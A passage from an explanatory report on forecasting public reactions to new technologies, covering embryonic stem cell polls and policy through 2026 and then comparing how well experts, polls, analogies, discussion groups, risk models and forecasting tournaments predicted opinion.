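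- Restrictions would drive research abroad. Supporters of embryo research often used this argument, although two-thirds of the public told Gallup they were not very worried about foreign competition.
- Embryo research would lead on to cloned children. Leon Kass had argued that once laboratories held cloned embryos, nobody could be sure of keeping them out of a womb.

### How the wording changed the answer

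Most Americans had not made up their minds. When Gallup asked in July 2001 whether the government should fund stem cell research, 57% chose "don't know enough to say", one of the answers offered, while 30% were in favour and 13% against. Interviewers then explained in a few sentences that clinics might discard the embryos anyway and that the research might lead to treatments. Support rose to 54% and opposition to 39%, and 7% still had no opinion.

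Pressure groups knew how to use this uncertainty. Matthew Nisbet, a communication researcher, reviewed more than 150 polls for *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 2004. Ohio State University's *As Stem-Cell Debate Heats Up, Public Still Uninformed And Undecided* (2004) describes his favourite contrast, between two polls from 2001:

| Sponsor | Description of the research | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Juvenile Diabetes Research Foundation | Uses extra embryos "donated to research" and may provide cures for eight well-known diseases or injuries | 65% in favour |
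| Catholic bishops' conference | "Experiments" on cells from "live" embryos that scientists would destroy in their first week, at the taxpayer's expense | 70% against |

Support in the bishops' poll can't have been above 30%, so the two results are at least 35 points apart. On Gallup's regular question about whether the research is morally acceptable, the highest and lowest results since 2002 differ by only 14 points.

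Each side complained about the other's poll questions. In June 2001 ABC News reported majority support for federal funding of embryonic stem cell research. Speaking for the bishops, Doerflinger objected in *Statement of Richard M. Doerflinger* (2001) that the poll had asked only about "stem cell research", which could include cells from adults. He added that parents could freeze spare embryos or give them to another couple, so research was not the only alternative to discarding them. These criticisms were fair, but in their own question the bishops mentioned no disease that the research might cure and called the work "experiments".

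A later survey showed that people who heard several versions often agreed with arguments on both sides. Levin (2008), in *Public Opinion and the Embryo Debates*, reports the answers of 1,003 Americans to a February 2008 poll for the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative institute that employed him:

| What the interviewer asked about | For the research | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research in general | 69% | 19% |
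| Embryonic research, after an explanation of where the cells come from | 52% | 42% |
| Whether it is ethical to destroy embryos to help cure disease | 41% | 51% |
| Whether the cost of the diseases outweighs the cost of destroying embryos | 54% | 39% |
| Whether nobody should destroy embryos for research, because they are developing human lives | 33% | 62% |

At least 16% must have agreed with both of the last two arguments, which point in opposite directions. No embryonic stem cell treatment existed by 2008, but 32% thought one did. Almost 40% of people who said they were familiar with the research made this mistake, compared with 23% of those who said they weren't.

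Levin concluded that politicians who claimed a settled majority were fooling themselves or trying to fool others. That is too strong if it means the polls contain no information, because asking the same question repeatedly can still reveal a change. In September 2010 the bishops sponsored a poll that again referred to "live embryos" and "federal tax dollars" (reproduced in PR Newswire's *Americans Want Taxes Used for Ethical Stem Cell Research*). Opposition was 47%, down from 70% nine years earlier, and support was 38%. This is good evidence that opposition had really weakened, because the bishops had no wish to find that result.

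### Bush's compromise and the party divide

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the government would fund research on existing lines of embryonic stem cells, but not on lines from embryos destroyed after that date. He said more than 60 lines existed, but only about 20 turned out to be usable. He also chose Kass to lead a new council on bioethics.

Gallup's *Americans' Views on Stem Cell Research* found that 60% approved of Bush's decision and 34% disapproved. Most of those who disapproved thought the limits were not strict enough. Yet a week earlier, 55% had said the government should fund research on leftover IVF embryos, most of which the decision excluded from funding. People seem to have liked the compromise without a firm view of where the limits should be.

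People who thought the research was morally wrong did not necessarily oppose it either. In July 2001, 54% of respondents called it morally wrong, but most of them (34% of all respondents) said it might still be necessary.

Gallup has asked since 2002 whether "medical research using stem cells obtained from human embryos" is morally acceptable. The wording favors the research because it mentions medicine but not the destruction of the embryos. Gallup's *Stem Cell Research* shows that 52% found it acceptable in 2002 and 39% found it wrong. Approval reached 64% by 2007, peaked at 66% in 2018 and 2020, and was 59% in May 2026. The share who call the research wrong has been 29% since 2024, while the share with no opinion rose from 4% to 8%, so the recent drop in approval does not reflect a rise in moral objections.

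The rise to 64% came before any patient had received embryonic stem cells in an approved trial, so successful treatment can't explain it. Hope for cures, which campaigners talked about constantly between 2001 and 2007, may explain some of it, but Gallup's series can't separate the campaigners' influence from other causes, such as growing familiarity with IVF.

The comparison with abortion was partly right. A Virginia Commonwealth University survey (VCU, 2004) found that views on stem cells were correlated with views on abortion and the Bible. In Gallup's May 2012 poll, 72% of Democrats found embryonic stem cell research acceptable, compared with 57% of independents and 44% of Republicans. The parties differed little on human cloning.

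However, more Republicans broke with their party over embryonic stem cell research than usually do over abortion. Nancy Reagan, whose husband had Alzheimer's disease, campaigned for the research. Orrin Hatch, an anti-abortion senator from Utah, sponsored a bill to ban reproductive cloning while protecting research cloning. Varmus testified in 2003 against a rival bill that would have banned both. Congress twice passed bills to widen federal funding for stem cell research, and Bush vetoed them in 2006 and 2007. Gallup had pointed out in 2005 that most Americans were morally troubled by abortion but not by this research.

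President Obama replaced Bush's policy in March 2009. His order let NIH fund research on new stem cell lines from leftover IVF embryos if someone else paid to create the lines. In August 2010 a federal judge ruled that this funding still violated Congress's ban on funding research that destroys embryos, as Catholic News Agency's *Poll* reported. An appeals court soon let the funding continue and overturned the ruling in 2011.

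### California pays for its own research

Bush's limits applied only to federal money, so states and private donors could still fund the restricted research. In November 2004 Californians voted on Proposition 71, which allowed the state to borrow $3 billion for stem cell research and gave priority to work that the federal government would not fund. Robert Klein, a property developer whose son had diabetes, led the campaign. Its advertisements featured patients and the actors Michael J. Fox, who has Parkinson's disease, and Christopher Reeve, who was paralysed and died weeks before the vote.

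That June, Nisbet had said the public would probably be swayed if advocates could make the link between research and cures dominate the news. The campaign did roughly that, and the measure passed with 59% of the vote. Some of the hope for cures was misplaced. Ronald Reagan's death from Alzheimer's disease had brought the issue back into the news, but many scientists thought Alzheimer's was a poor candidate for treatment with stem cells. Ronald McKay, a researcher at NIH, told the *Washington Post* that "people need a fairy tale".

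Economists working for the campaign made a forecast that is easier to check. They predicted that California would earn between $537 million and $1.1 billion in royalties over about 35 years. The state received its first payment, of roughly $190,000, in 2018. Larger payments have followed, and more than a decade of the forecast period remains, but the state had received only a small fraction of the lower figure when the original funding was running out.

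In November 2020 Californians approved another $5.5 billion through Proposition 14, by only 51% to 49%. The narrow result doesn't show that moral opposition had grown. Gallup's national approval figure was at its peak that year, and many of the measure's critics objected to debt and to how the state's stem cell agency was run, or argued that federal money was now available.

The prediction that research would move abroad also proved less accurate because much of it moved to California instead. A few scientists did leave, including Roger Pedersen, who went from San Francisco to Cambridge in England in 2001. The sociologists Jason Owen-Smith and Jennifer McCormick found that American teams' share of papers on human embryonic stem cells fell from about a third in 2002 to about a quarter in 2004, although the teams published more papers. In the longer run, the United States kept its lead. According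 to the International Society for Stem Cell Research, almost half of the world's clinical trials of products from these cells were there in late 2024.

### Britain, Germany and research cloning

European countries regulated embryonic stem cell research very differently. Britain already licensed research on embryos up to 14 days old, and in 2001 Parliament added the study of serious disease to the permitted purposes. This allowed scientists to create embryos for stem cells, including by cloning. The regulator issued its first licence for research cloning in 2004, to a team in Newcastle.

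In 1990 Germany made it a crime to create or use embryos for research. In 2002 its parliament allowed scientists to import embryonic stem cells for important research, but only from lines that existed before that year. Parliament wanted the cut-off, which closely resembled Bush's rule, to prevent German demand from leading to the destruction of embryos. German scientists complained that the old lines were inferior, and in 2008 parliament moved the date to May 2007. A forecast that Europe as a whole would accept or reject the research would have been wrong about one of these countries.

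Britain also provides the best test of Kass's warning about cloned embryos. It has permitted research cloning but banned reproductive cloning for a quarter of a century, and there has been no confirmed birth of a cloned child. The test is fairly weak, since few laboratories ever produced cloned human embryos. Hwang Woo-suk, a South Korean scientist, claimed in 2004 to have obtained stem cells from one, but investigators found that he had fabricated his results. A team in Oregon finally obtained them in 2013.

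Approval of embryo research did not make Americans more favorable to cloning either. Gallup found in August 2001 that 68% supported government funding for stem cells from adults, 55% for cells from leftover IVF embryos, 46% for cells from embryos created for research and 28% for cells from cloning. VCU found that support for stem cell research rose from 47% to 53% between 2003 and 2004 while opposition to cloning also grew. In Levin's 2008 survey, only 18% supported cloning embryos for research, while 25% supported cloning to produce a child. The interviewers had stressed that research would destroy the embryo, which probably lowered support for research cloning. Even so, the result contradicts the common assumption that people always object less to research cloning than to reproductive cloning.

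### Stem cells without embryos

The main medical attraction of research cloning was that a cloned embryo would have almost the same genes as the patient, so the patient's immune system might accept its cells. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University and his colleague Kazutoshi Takahashi found another way to get matching cells. They inserted four genes into skin cells from mice, which returned the cells to a state much like that of embryonic stem cells. Yamanaka's and Thomson's teams both did this with human cells in November 2007. Scientists call these induced pluripotent stem cells, or iPS cells, and making them requires no egg or embryo.

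Few of the earlier forecasts had allowed for this. Opponents had long urged scientists to use alternatives, but they mostly meant stem cells from adults and umbilical cords. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission had rejected adult stem cells as a substitute in 1999, with good reason, because they could not do the same things as embryonic ones. Neither side was counting on scientists turning an ordinary skin cell into the equivalent of an embryonic one. Kass's council did discuss the idea in 2005, two years before anyone achieved it with human cells.

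Thomson called the discovery "the beginning of the end of the controversy". The new cells met the objection to destroying embryos without requiring anyone to change their mind about what an embryo is. Levin's survey is consistent with this. After hearing about the new cells, 48% of respondents said they were more likely to support destroying embryos for research and 44% said less likely, which suggests that most were repeating their existing views. But 66% agreed that the debate could now end, a figure that is probably too high because the interviewer had just told them that people on all sides considered the new cells uncontroversial.

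Levin expected the discovery to weaken the case for public funding of embryonic research, but Obama widened that funding just over a year later. The discovery affected research cloning more quickly. Pollsters had mostly stopped asking about it by 2010, and the Center for Genetics and Society's *CGS Summary of Public Opinion Polls* attributes its declining relevance largely to iPS cells.

Scientists still used embryonic stem cells, partly as a standard for checking iPS cells. NIH had approved 503 lines by January 2026 but had added none since December 2023. NIH (2026) reports that its spending on embryonic cells had levelled off since 2019, while spending on iPS cells was still rising.

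### Treatments and funding by 2026

Tarne (2023), a critic of the research, describes the early promises as "almost unprecedented hype" and quotes two NIH officials who told senators in 2000 that virtually every realm of medicine might benefit. Most scientists avoided giving dates, but politicians were bolder. In October 2004 John Edwards, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, said that if John Kerry became president, people like Christopher Reeve would get up from their wheelchairs and walk. Kerry lost, so nobody could test the forecast as stated, but relaxing the rules in 2009 did not produce such a cure.

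The company Geron began the first approved trial in 2010, in patients with spinal cord injuries, and stopped it a year later to save money. The most encouraging results so far are in type 1 diabetes. Douglas Melton, a Harvard biologist, testified about stem cells to the Senate in January 1999 on behalf of a diabetes charity. His laboratory later learned to turn embryonic stem cells into cells that make insulin. In 2025 researchers reported that 10 of 12 patients who received a full dose of such cells no longer needed insulin injections a year later, though they have to take drugs to prevent rejection.

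By April 2026, more than 27 years after Thomson's announcement, treatments for type 1 diabetes, Parkinson's disease and one form of epilepsy had reached Phase III, according to the ISSCR. Phase III is normally the last stage of testing before a company seeks approval. The commission's forecast of "some years away" was correct but too vague to help anyone plan.

Obama's rules remained in force through 2025. On 23 January 2026, NIH stopped reviewing new embryonic lines and asked for comments on reducing its reliance on embryonic stem cells, though scientists with federal grants could keep using the lines already approved. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, spoke of moving beyond "practices becoming obsolete" (NIH). Eighteen years earlier, Levin had expected a similar argument to succeed.

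The ISSCR replied that iPS cells do not replace embryonic ones and that the pause could disrupt trials as they neared success. The Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, welcomed the review in its *Public Comment* (2026) and asked NIH to end the funding. Comments closed on 24 April, and NIH had posted no decision on its consultation page by June.

### The forecasts by outcome

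| Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2001: opponents face an uphill battle | Approval | Right: since 2002 the share who call the research wrong has never exceeded 39% |
| Supporters, about 2001: cures will win the public over | Approval | Approval rose, but before there were any cures |
| National Bioethics Advisory Commission, 1999: no single policy will easily bridge the differences | Legal permission and organised opposition | Right: presidents changed the policy in 2001 and 2009, and NIH reopened it in 2026 |
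| Supporters, about 2001: restrictions will drive research abroad | Uptake by scientists | Partly right for a few years, wrong by 2024 |
| Kass, late 1990s: cloned embryos in laboratories will lead to cloned children | Uptake | Wrong so far, though few laboratories made such embryos |
| Opponents, about 2001: accepting embryo research will lead people to accept cloning | Approval | Wrong: in 2026, 59% of Americans accept the research and 9% accept human cloning |
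| Thomson, 2007: the controversy is beginning to end | Organised opposition | Right about its prominence, but campaigners were still fighting over funding in 2026 |
| Levin, 2008: iPS cells will weaken the case for public funding | Legal permission | Wrong in 2009, more plausible since the 2026 pause |

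## Which forecasting methods did better

The histories of the five technologies contain dozens of forecasts. The table lists one prominent forecast for each, along with what happened on all four outcomes.

| Technology | Forecast | Method | Approval | Uptake | Legal permission | Organised opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organ transplants | Medawar, 1968: they will become routine because people want to live | One expert's judgement | Above 90% in American surveys since 1993 | Routine for patients, but donors are scarce | Allowed, after long delays for hearts in Britain and Japan | Weak, except in Japan |
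| IVF | Watson, supposedly 1974: "All hell will break loose" | One expert's warning | 60% of Americans in favour days after the first birth | Routine in much of the rich world by 1991 | Treatment allowed; little US federal money for research | Lasting in the US, mainly over embryos |
| GM food in Europe | Monsanto, about 1996: nobody will care about plant breeding | Apparently an analogy with American shoppers | 61% against encouraging it in 2010 | Rare in shops, common in animal feed | No new crops approved from late 1998 to 2004 | Strong |
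| Human cloning | Silver, late 1990s: the revulsion will fade, as it did for IVF | Analogy with IVF | 9% of Americans found it acceptable in 2026 | No confirmed birth | Illegal in many countries, but not under US federal law | Mostly over research cloning, since few people defended cloned babies |
| Embryonic stem cells | Gallup, 2001: opponents face an uphill battle | Hypothetical poll | 59% of Americans found the research acceptable in 2026 | Several treatments in late trials | US funding rules changed in 2001 and 2009 and came under review in 2026 | Persistent, but less prominent since 2007 |

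Medawar was right about patients, and Gallup about approval. Monsanto and Silver were wrong, as was Watson if he meant that ordinary people would be outraged.

The number of right and wrong forecasts in the table depends on which forecast represents each technology, so it is a poor measure of how well each method works. If the table used Watson's accurate 1971 estimate of when IVF would become routine, individual experts would look much better. It is fairer to compare how each method failed and whether it failed the same way twice.

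### Experts and expert panels

The individual experts who did best considered a particular group whose cooperation the technology needed. De Bakey and Dukeminier considered organ donors, and Jamie Grifo considered fertility patients. Experts did worse when they reasoned about the public as a whole, as Watson did when he predicted that all hell would break loose and Richard Seed did when he promised that people would get used to cloning.

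A forecaster's self-interest was a weaker warning sign than one might expect. Pierre Soupart correctly forecast that IVF would soon be unremarkable, even though he wanted a federal grant to research it. Seed also had a stake in his forecast, which was badly wrong, because he wanted investors.

Expert panels were better at forecasting what would be possible than what people would accept. RAND's Delphi panel on population agreed far more about when birth control would be available than about whether people would accept it. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission did well in 1999 by forecasting only that no single policy could easily bridge the differences over stem cells. That forecast was more useful to a laboratory planning its funding than a confident prediction that either side would win.

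### Polls before first use

Hypothetical polls can mislead because many respondents have no opinion until an interviewer asks for one. In the late 1970s the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about the Public Affairs Act, which did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion on it. Most answers about a new technology have a firmer basis than that. But the wording of a question strongly influences people who form their opinion during the interview, which is how one pressure group could find 65% in favour of stem cell research and another could find 70% against it in the same year.

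Even people with firm opinions may be bad at predicting how they will feel later. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, who study people's predictions of their own emotions ("affective forecasting"), have found that people usually overestimate how strongly and how long events will affect them. In research they published with colleagues in 1998, assistant professors expected that being denied tenure, a permanent post, would make them much less happy for years. But academics who had been denied tenure in the previous five years were about as happy as those who had received it.

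Gilbert and Wilson give two main reasons why people mispredict their own reactions. People who imagine an event concentrate on it and forget that the rest of life will go on. They also underestimate their ability to make peace with what happens, especially when they cannot change it. In a later experiment by Gilbert and Jane Ebert, photography students chose one of their prints to keep. Those who couldn't exchange it afterwards came to like it more than those who could, but other students expected no difference.

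This might explain why alarm about a technology fades. Someone who told Harris pollsters in 1969 that test-tube babies were against God's will may have pictured only a laboratory. Fifteen years later, the same person might have had neighbours who had used IVF, and might have thought of their child mostly as an ordinary child.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the experiments measured happiness after events in people's own lives, not whether they thought a practice was right. Linda Levine and her colleagues argued in 2012 that the studies exaggerate the error, because people predict how they will feel about a particular event but researchers then ask them how they feel in general. Gilbert and Wilson dispute this. Their theory applies to hopes as well as fears, so it also suggests that people will get less lasting joy from a cure than they expect.

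People do get used to some things they once opposed. Fewer than 40% of Stockholm's residents supported a congestion charge shortly before a trial began in 2006, and just over half of the city's voters backed it in a referendum after the trial. Nobody has comparable before-and-after polls for IVF.

Polls about hypothetical human cloning predicted later opinion well. Americans were almost as opposed to it in 2026 as in 2001, though they have not yet had the chance to get used to cloned people. European polls in 1996 also pointed to political trouble over GM food.

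One way to tell whether a hypothetical poll is useful or misleading is to check whether its majority holds when the question is reworded. Around 2000, support for human cloning ranged from 7%, when Gallup asked only whether it was acceptable, to 33%, when Yankelovich described it as a way to give infertile couples more embryos, so neither wording came near majority support. The two pressure groups' polls on stem cells had opposite majorities, so a careful forecaster would not have picked a winner from them alone. For IVF before 1978, forecasters had little evidence except the question about God's will, which nobody had asked in a friendlier way. This check fits all three cases, but such a rule is easy to find once the results are known.

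Polls that asked about hypothetical choices were the least reliable guide to uptake. Forecasts based on them would have underestimated how many people would buy Britain's genetically modified tomato purée and overestimated how many would register as organ donors.

### Polls after first use

Polls were more reliable once people had seen the technology. A 1981 forecast that most Australians would continue to approve of IVF for married couples would have been right for at least the next twenty years.

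That forecast would not have covered single women or lesbian couples. Early polls are most useful for finding the parts of a practice that divide people even when they approve of the whole, as discarding embryos did in the August 1978 Harris poll.

Approval can also fall as a technology spreads, as it did for insect-protected crops in the United States. The reaction to a first product may be a poor guide to the reaction to the next one. British shoppers bought the tomato purée but objected to the soya that followed it.

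### Forecasts by analogy

Some of the largest errors came from analogies, including Monsanto's about Europe and Silver's about cloning, although Silver's has not yet been tested by the birth of a healthy cloned child. Opponents of stem cell research also wrongly expected people who accepted the research to come to accept cloning. The comparison between stem cells and abortion was more accurate, but still only partly right.

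A well-known forecast by analogy compared nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, to GM crops, which had met a backlash. In September 2004 the British think tank Demos warned that companies could face a similar backlash unless public debate began earlier, as Pincock reported in *Avoiding a nanotech backlash*. Nerlich (2018) observed that nanotechnology had never provoked the outcry that academics anticipated.

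Demos's forecast was conditional, so the calm does not refute it if early debate prevented the backlash. Governments and universities did organise discussions about nanotechnology, but most people took little notice of the subject, and a handful of workshops is unlikely to have calmed a whole country. The simpler explanation is that most people encountered nanotechnology as an ingredient in products such as sunscreen and had no particular reason to think about it. But GM soya was also a hidden ingredient, and it did provoke a backlash, so this explanation works better in hindsight than it would have worked as a forecast.

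In these cases forecasters chose one earlier technology because it looked similar, then assumed the public would notice the same similarity. A better approach is to list several comparable technologies before looking at how people received them, then count the outcomes. In 2004 someone forecasting the reaction to nanotechnology could have considered mobile phones, synthetic fabrics and food irradiation as well as GM crops. Public reactions to those technologies differed, so considering them would at least have discouraged a confident forecast.

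### Small groups that discuss the technology

Organised discussion has a good record in Britain, though all the evidence concerns GM food. The London panel of 1994 and the Lancaster groups of 1996 gave early warning of what would upset people, and the recruited groups in "GM Nation?" showed that learning more does not always make people less concerned.

Discussion groups were useful because people had time to say what their approval depended on. A poll might record that someone supports genetically modified food, while in a discussion the same person might explain that they support it only if they have a choice. A company could have checked whether its plans met that condition.

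However, a small group cannot show how many other people agree with it. The method works best alongside a poll, where the group suggests the conditions and the poll measures how common they are. The method also reveals little about people who refuse to take part, some of whom may later organise a boycott.

### Prediction from features of the technology

Psychologists have tried to explain reactions to a technology by the features people see in it. In a study that Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues published in 1978, 76 people in Oregon rated 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, vaccinations and swimming. They rated the benefits and risks of each, and nine characteristics of the risk, such as whether people chose it, could control it or dreaded it.

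Many of these characteristics tended to occur together, so the researchers reduced them to two main dimensions, which Slovic later called "dread risk" and "unknown risk". A dreaded risk seems uncontrollable, fatal and able to kill many people at once. An unknown risk is new, invisible or slow to show its effects. Slovic found that the more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted governments to regulate it, even when it had killed few people, as in the standard example of nuclear power.

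The Swiss psychologist Michael Siegrist added trust. In his model, summarised in *The Effects of Epistemic Trust and Social Trust on Public Acceptance*, people accept a technology if they see large benefits and small risks. Trust in the people responsible for it works indirectly, by changing how large the benefits and risks seem. In its simplest form, with every quantity on the same scale, the model is:

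Acceptance = b × perceived benefit − r × perceived risk

Suppose acceptance rises by b for each unit of perceived benefit and falls by r for each unit of perceived risk. If one more unit of trust raises perceived benefit by m units and lowers perceived risk by n units, acceptance rises by bm + rn. For example, if b is 0.5, r is 0.3, m is 0.4 and n is 0.5, acceptance rises by 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35. If the technology offers no benefit that trust could help people see, m is zero and acceptance rises by only 0.15. This may partly explain why official assurances did so little to increase acceptance of modified soya.

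Surveys fit the model fairly well. *Building public trust and acceptance towards spray-on RNAi biopesticides* lists a telephone survey of 693 people in Switzerland that found trust had an indirect effect on acceptance of gene technology. *Social acceptance of genetic engineering technology* applied the model to farm animals and found that perceived benefit had the greatest effect.

But a benefit does not always win people over. The review *Consumer acceptance of and willingness to pay for food nanotechnology* describes two Swiss surveys (of 255 and 260 people) in which people put a negative value on foods made with nanotechnology, even when the foods had clear health benefits, and preferred to get the same kind of benefit from natural additives. It also matters whom people trust. *Neophobia, Trust, and Perceived Risk in Consumer Responses to Sustainability-Relevant Food Innovations*, a 2026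 review, found that higher trust generally went with more favourable responses, but trust in scientists, regulators, producers and shops had different effects.

### Did these models predict anything?

Most of this research explained reactions after they had happened. Researchers usually measured trust, perceived benefit and acceptance in the same interview. Someone who already dislikes modified food will probably call it risky and useless and its makers dishonest, so these answers may partly result from the attitude they are supposed to explain. Even if Siegrist's model is correct, a forecaster in 1990 would have had to predict which benefits and risks Europeans would see in modified food in 1999, which is almost as hard as predicting acceptance directly.

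*Socio-psychological determinants of public acceptance of technologies* (Gupta, Fischer and Frewer, 2012) reviewed 292 papers on ten technologies and grouped the influences that researchers had studied into 31 kinds. Perceived risk came up 86 times, trust 63 times and perceived benefit 51 times, but these counts only reflect what interested researchers. Most of the papers appeared after companies had begun selling the technology and people had begun to worry. Gupta and her colleagues knew of no systematic comparison of how well the different influences predict acceptance.

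Gupta and her colleagues included "controversy" and "scare OR fear" in their search terms, so their review could not include much about technologies that people accepted quietly. This is a serious gap for a forecaster, because finding that people distrusted the makers of ten controversial technologies doesn't show whether they distrusted the makers of microwave ovens just as much. Gupta and her colleagues recommended studying uncontroversial technologies for this reason.

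Comparisons over time are a harder test, and the Italian evidence is mixed. *Consumer Awareness and Acceptance of Biotechnological Solutions for Gluten-Free Products* compared a 2020 survey with one from 2003, when 52% of 994 Italians had called certain uses of gene transfer morally unacceptable. By 2020 people found such uses more helpful and acceptable but saw as much risk as before, so greater perceived benefit could explain the rise in acceptance, while perceived risk could not. The two surveys had different samples, so the comparison is rough.

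Slovic came close to making a forecast in *Science* in 1987, when he warned that even a small accident in a poorly understood system, such as a genetics laboratory, could have immense social consequences if people took it as a sign of worse to come. The recall of StarLink corn in 2000 was perhaps the nearest American equivalent, although it involved food rather than a laboratory. The recall cost companies a great deal of money, but Americans kept eating genetically modified food.

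Steven Currall and his colleagues measured views of nanotechnology before most people knew much about it. In 2006 they published the public's ratings of the risks and benefits of 44 technologies, and nanotechnology fell near the middle, next to stem cell research. Currall's comment that "the jury is still out", reported in Physics World's *A public risk*, was sensible but did not forecast how the public would react.

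IVF shows why a list of a technology's features is not enough to predict how the public will react. The procedure was new, many people found it unnatural and nobody knew the risks to the child, so it had several of the features that are supposed to cause rejection. It also offered infertile couples a great benefit. To predict that this benefit would outweigh the rest, a forecaster in 1977 would have had to weight each feature in advance. Nobody in the five histories published a set of weights and then applied it to a new technology.

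### What larger studies of technology forecasts found

Several researchers have checked hundreds of forecasts at a time, which reduces the effect of luck. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002) reported in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* that about 80% of their forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field. He suggested that computing had been easier to forecast because its progress followed steady, visible trends.

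Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that eight experts judged the list of technology forecasts for Albright on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". About 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate. Direct satellite broadcasts to homes ranked near the top for accuracy, and human hibernation near the bottom.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser thinks this most likely means they gave each innovation about a 90% chance, though their wording leaves some doubt. If so, their Brier score was roughly 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every innovation a 50% chance.

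Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine attributes of forecasts, including the method, the kind of technology and the type of publication, affected accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts did better than long-term ones. Experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. The research began with 310 verifiable forecasts, and an extension for the US Defense Department raised the number to 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

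*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives Fye's success rates as 38–39% for forecasts of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the time horizon on either side of the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 1970 for 1990 succeeded if the event happened between 1984 and 1996. Longer forecasts did much worse even though their windows were wider.

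Kott and Perconti found better results when they assessed 81 forecasts, published between 1991 and 2000, of military technology in 2020. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the forecasts' accuracy, which was high overall, especially for information technology. But the forecasters only had to be right that the technology would exist. Kott and Perconti ignored whether armies had adopted it, because that depends on politics and war, which they thought "deserve to be forecasted separately".

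Under the rule these studies used, a 1980 forecast that companies would sell GM food by 2000 would have counted as entirely true, even though British supermarkets were removing it from their shelves at the time. Most of the studies' results apply only to forecasts of whether a technology will arrive. They are still useful because forecasters of public reaction often went wrong about the technology first, as they did with heart transplants and cloning.

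A few studies scored forecasts of uptake or social change. Kott and Perconti describe a research programme that forecast when technologies would reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. Its ten-year forecasts were typically wrong by one to three years. In another study, forecasters in 1981 predicted that nine possible developments in mental health care would happen and nine others would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions were right, a result that coin tosses would match or beat about 5% of the time. *Forecasting consumer adoption of information technology and services* (Klopfenstein, 1989) reviewed forecasts of the market for video recorders and videodisc players, and noted how little research of this kind existed. None of these innovations faced nearly as much opposition as embryo research.

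Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for studies of how well people forecast ten or more years ahead. He concluded that it was hard to learn much from them because old forecasts were too vague, rarely came with probabilities, and usually had no simple alternative forecast to compare them with. He also found the comparison with random guessing in Fye's study unconvincing. The finding about time horizon is probably correct, since other studies agree with it and it has an obvious explanation. Quantitative methods may have done better partly because of the kinds of question that people choose to answer with numbers.

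### Forecasts of opinion itself

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) is the closest large test of how well experts forecast social attitudes. In May 2020, 86 teams of scientists received 39 months of American data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, support for each political party and racial bias, and forecast each month of the following year. The study compared their forecasts with those of 802 members of the public and three simple statistical methods: the historical average, a random walk and a straight-line trend.

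The organisers measured accuracy with the mean absolute scaled error:

MASE = average size of the forecast errors / average monthly change in the past data

A score of 1 means that the forecasts were as accurate as predicting, during the earlier period, that each month would be the same as the one before. On average, the scientists did worse than that on nine of the 12 measures. They beat all three statistical methods on only one measure and were significantly more accurate than the public on four.

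The pandemic makes these results look somewhat worse than they are, because the past data came from calmer months, but the public and the statistical methods faced the same pandemic. In a second tournament, which began in November 2020 with 120 teams and six more months of data, the scientists did beat all three methods on five of the 12 measures. Teams did better if they knew the subject, came from several disciplines and used simple models based on past data. Only one of the first tournament's top teams was among the winners of the second, so a single good result was weak evidence of skill.

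None of the 12 measures concerned a technology, and a year is a short time. The results are still evidence against simply asking social scientists how opinion will move. Before trusting an elaborate theory, it is worth checking whether it predicts better than assuming that opinion will stay the same. That assumption would have been very accurate for American views on cloning since 2001 but badly wrong for British views on GM food in 1998.

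Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, had more success with a theory about moral arguments. They think arguments about harm, fairness and liberty persuade both liberals and conservatives, while arguments about authority or purity mainly persuade conservatives. An opinion should therefore spread if it is easier to defend with the arguments that persuade both groups.

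To measure this "argument advantage", the researchers ask people which arguments on a list support an opinion and which support the opposite one. For each widely accepted argument, they subtract the share who chose it for the opposite opinion from the share who chose it for the opinion itself, and then take the average. The result, A, lies between −1 and 1. The forecast t years ahead is:

logit(future support) = logit(current support) + (α + βA) × t

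The logit of a share y is the natural logarithm of y / (1 − y). Using it keeps forecasts between 0% and 100%. From data up to 2018, the researchers estimated α as 0.00 and β as 0.24. If 30% of people now hold an opinion with an advantage of 0.2, its logit will rise by 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048 a year, and support will reach about 41% after ten years.

The team published forecasts for 102 opinions before new survey data came out, and could check 60 of them in 2021. They were right about the direction of change for 68%, compared with 60% for a method that extended past trends. They were less successful at predicting the size of changes, with a typical error of about 5.4 percentage points, only slightly better than the 5.7 points from assuming no change. Some of the largest misses came after the police killing of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol, which moved opinion in ways that the theory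 could not foresee. When the researchers left out 14 related questions, they were right about 76% of directions, but they had not planned this analysis. The survey had also moved from in-person interviews to the internet, and its response rate had fallen from 60% to 17%.

This method can be used on a practice that pollsters have never asked about, which is what a forecaster of a new technology needs. But the arguments for and against a technology may change when people see it working, and the starting level of support may be little more than a reaction to the question's wording. Trying the method on a technology that is just arriving would be informative.

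### Forecasting tournaments

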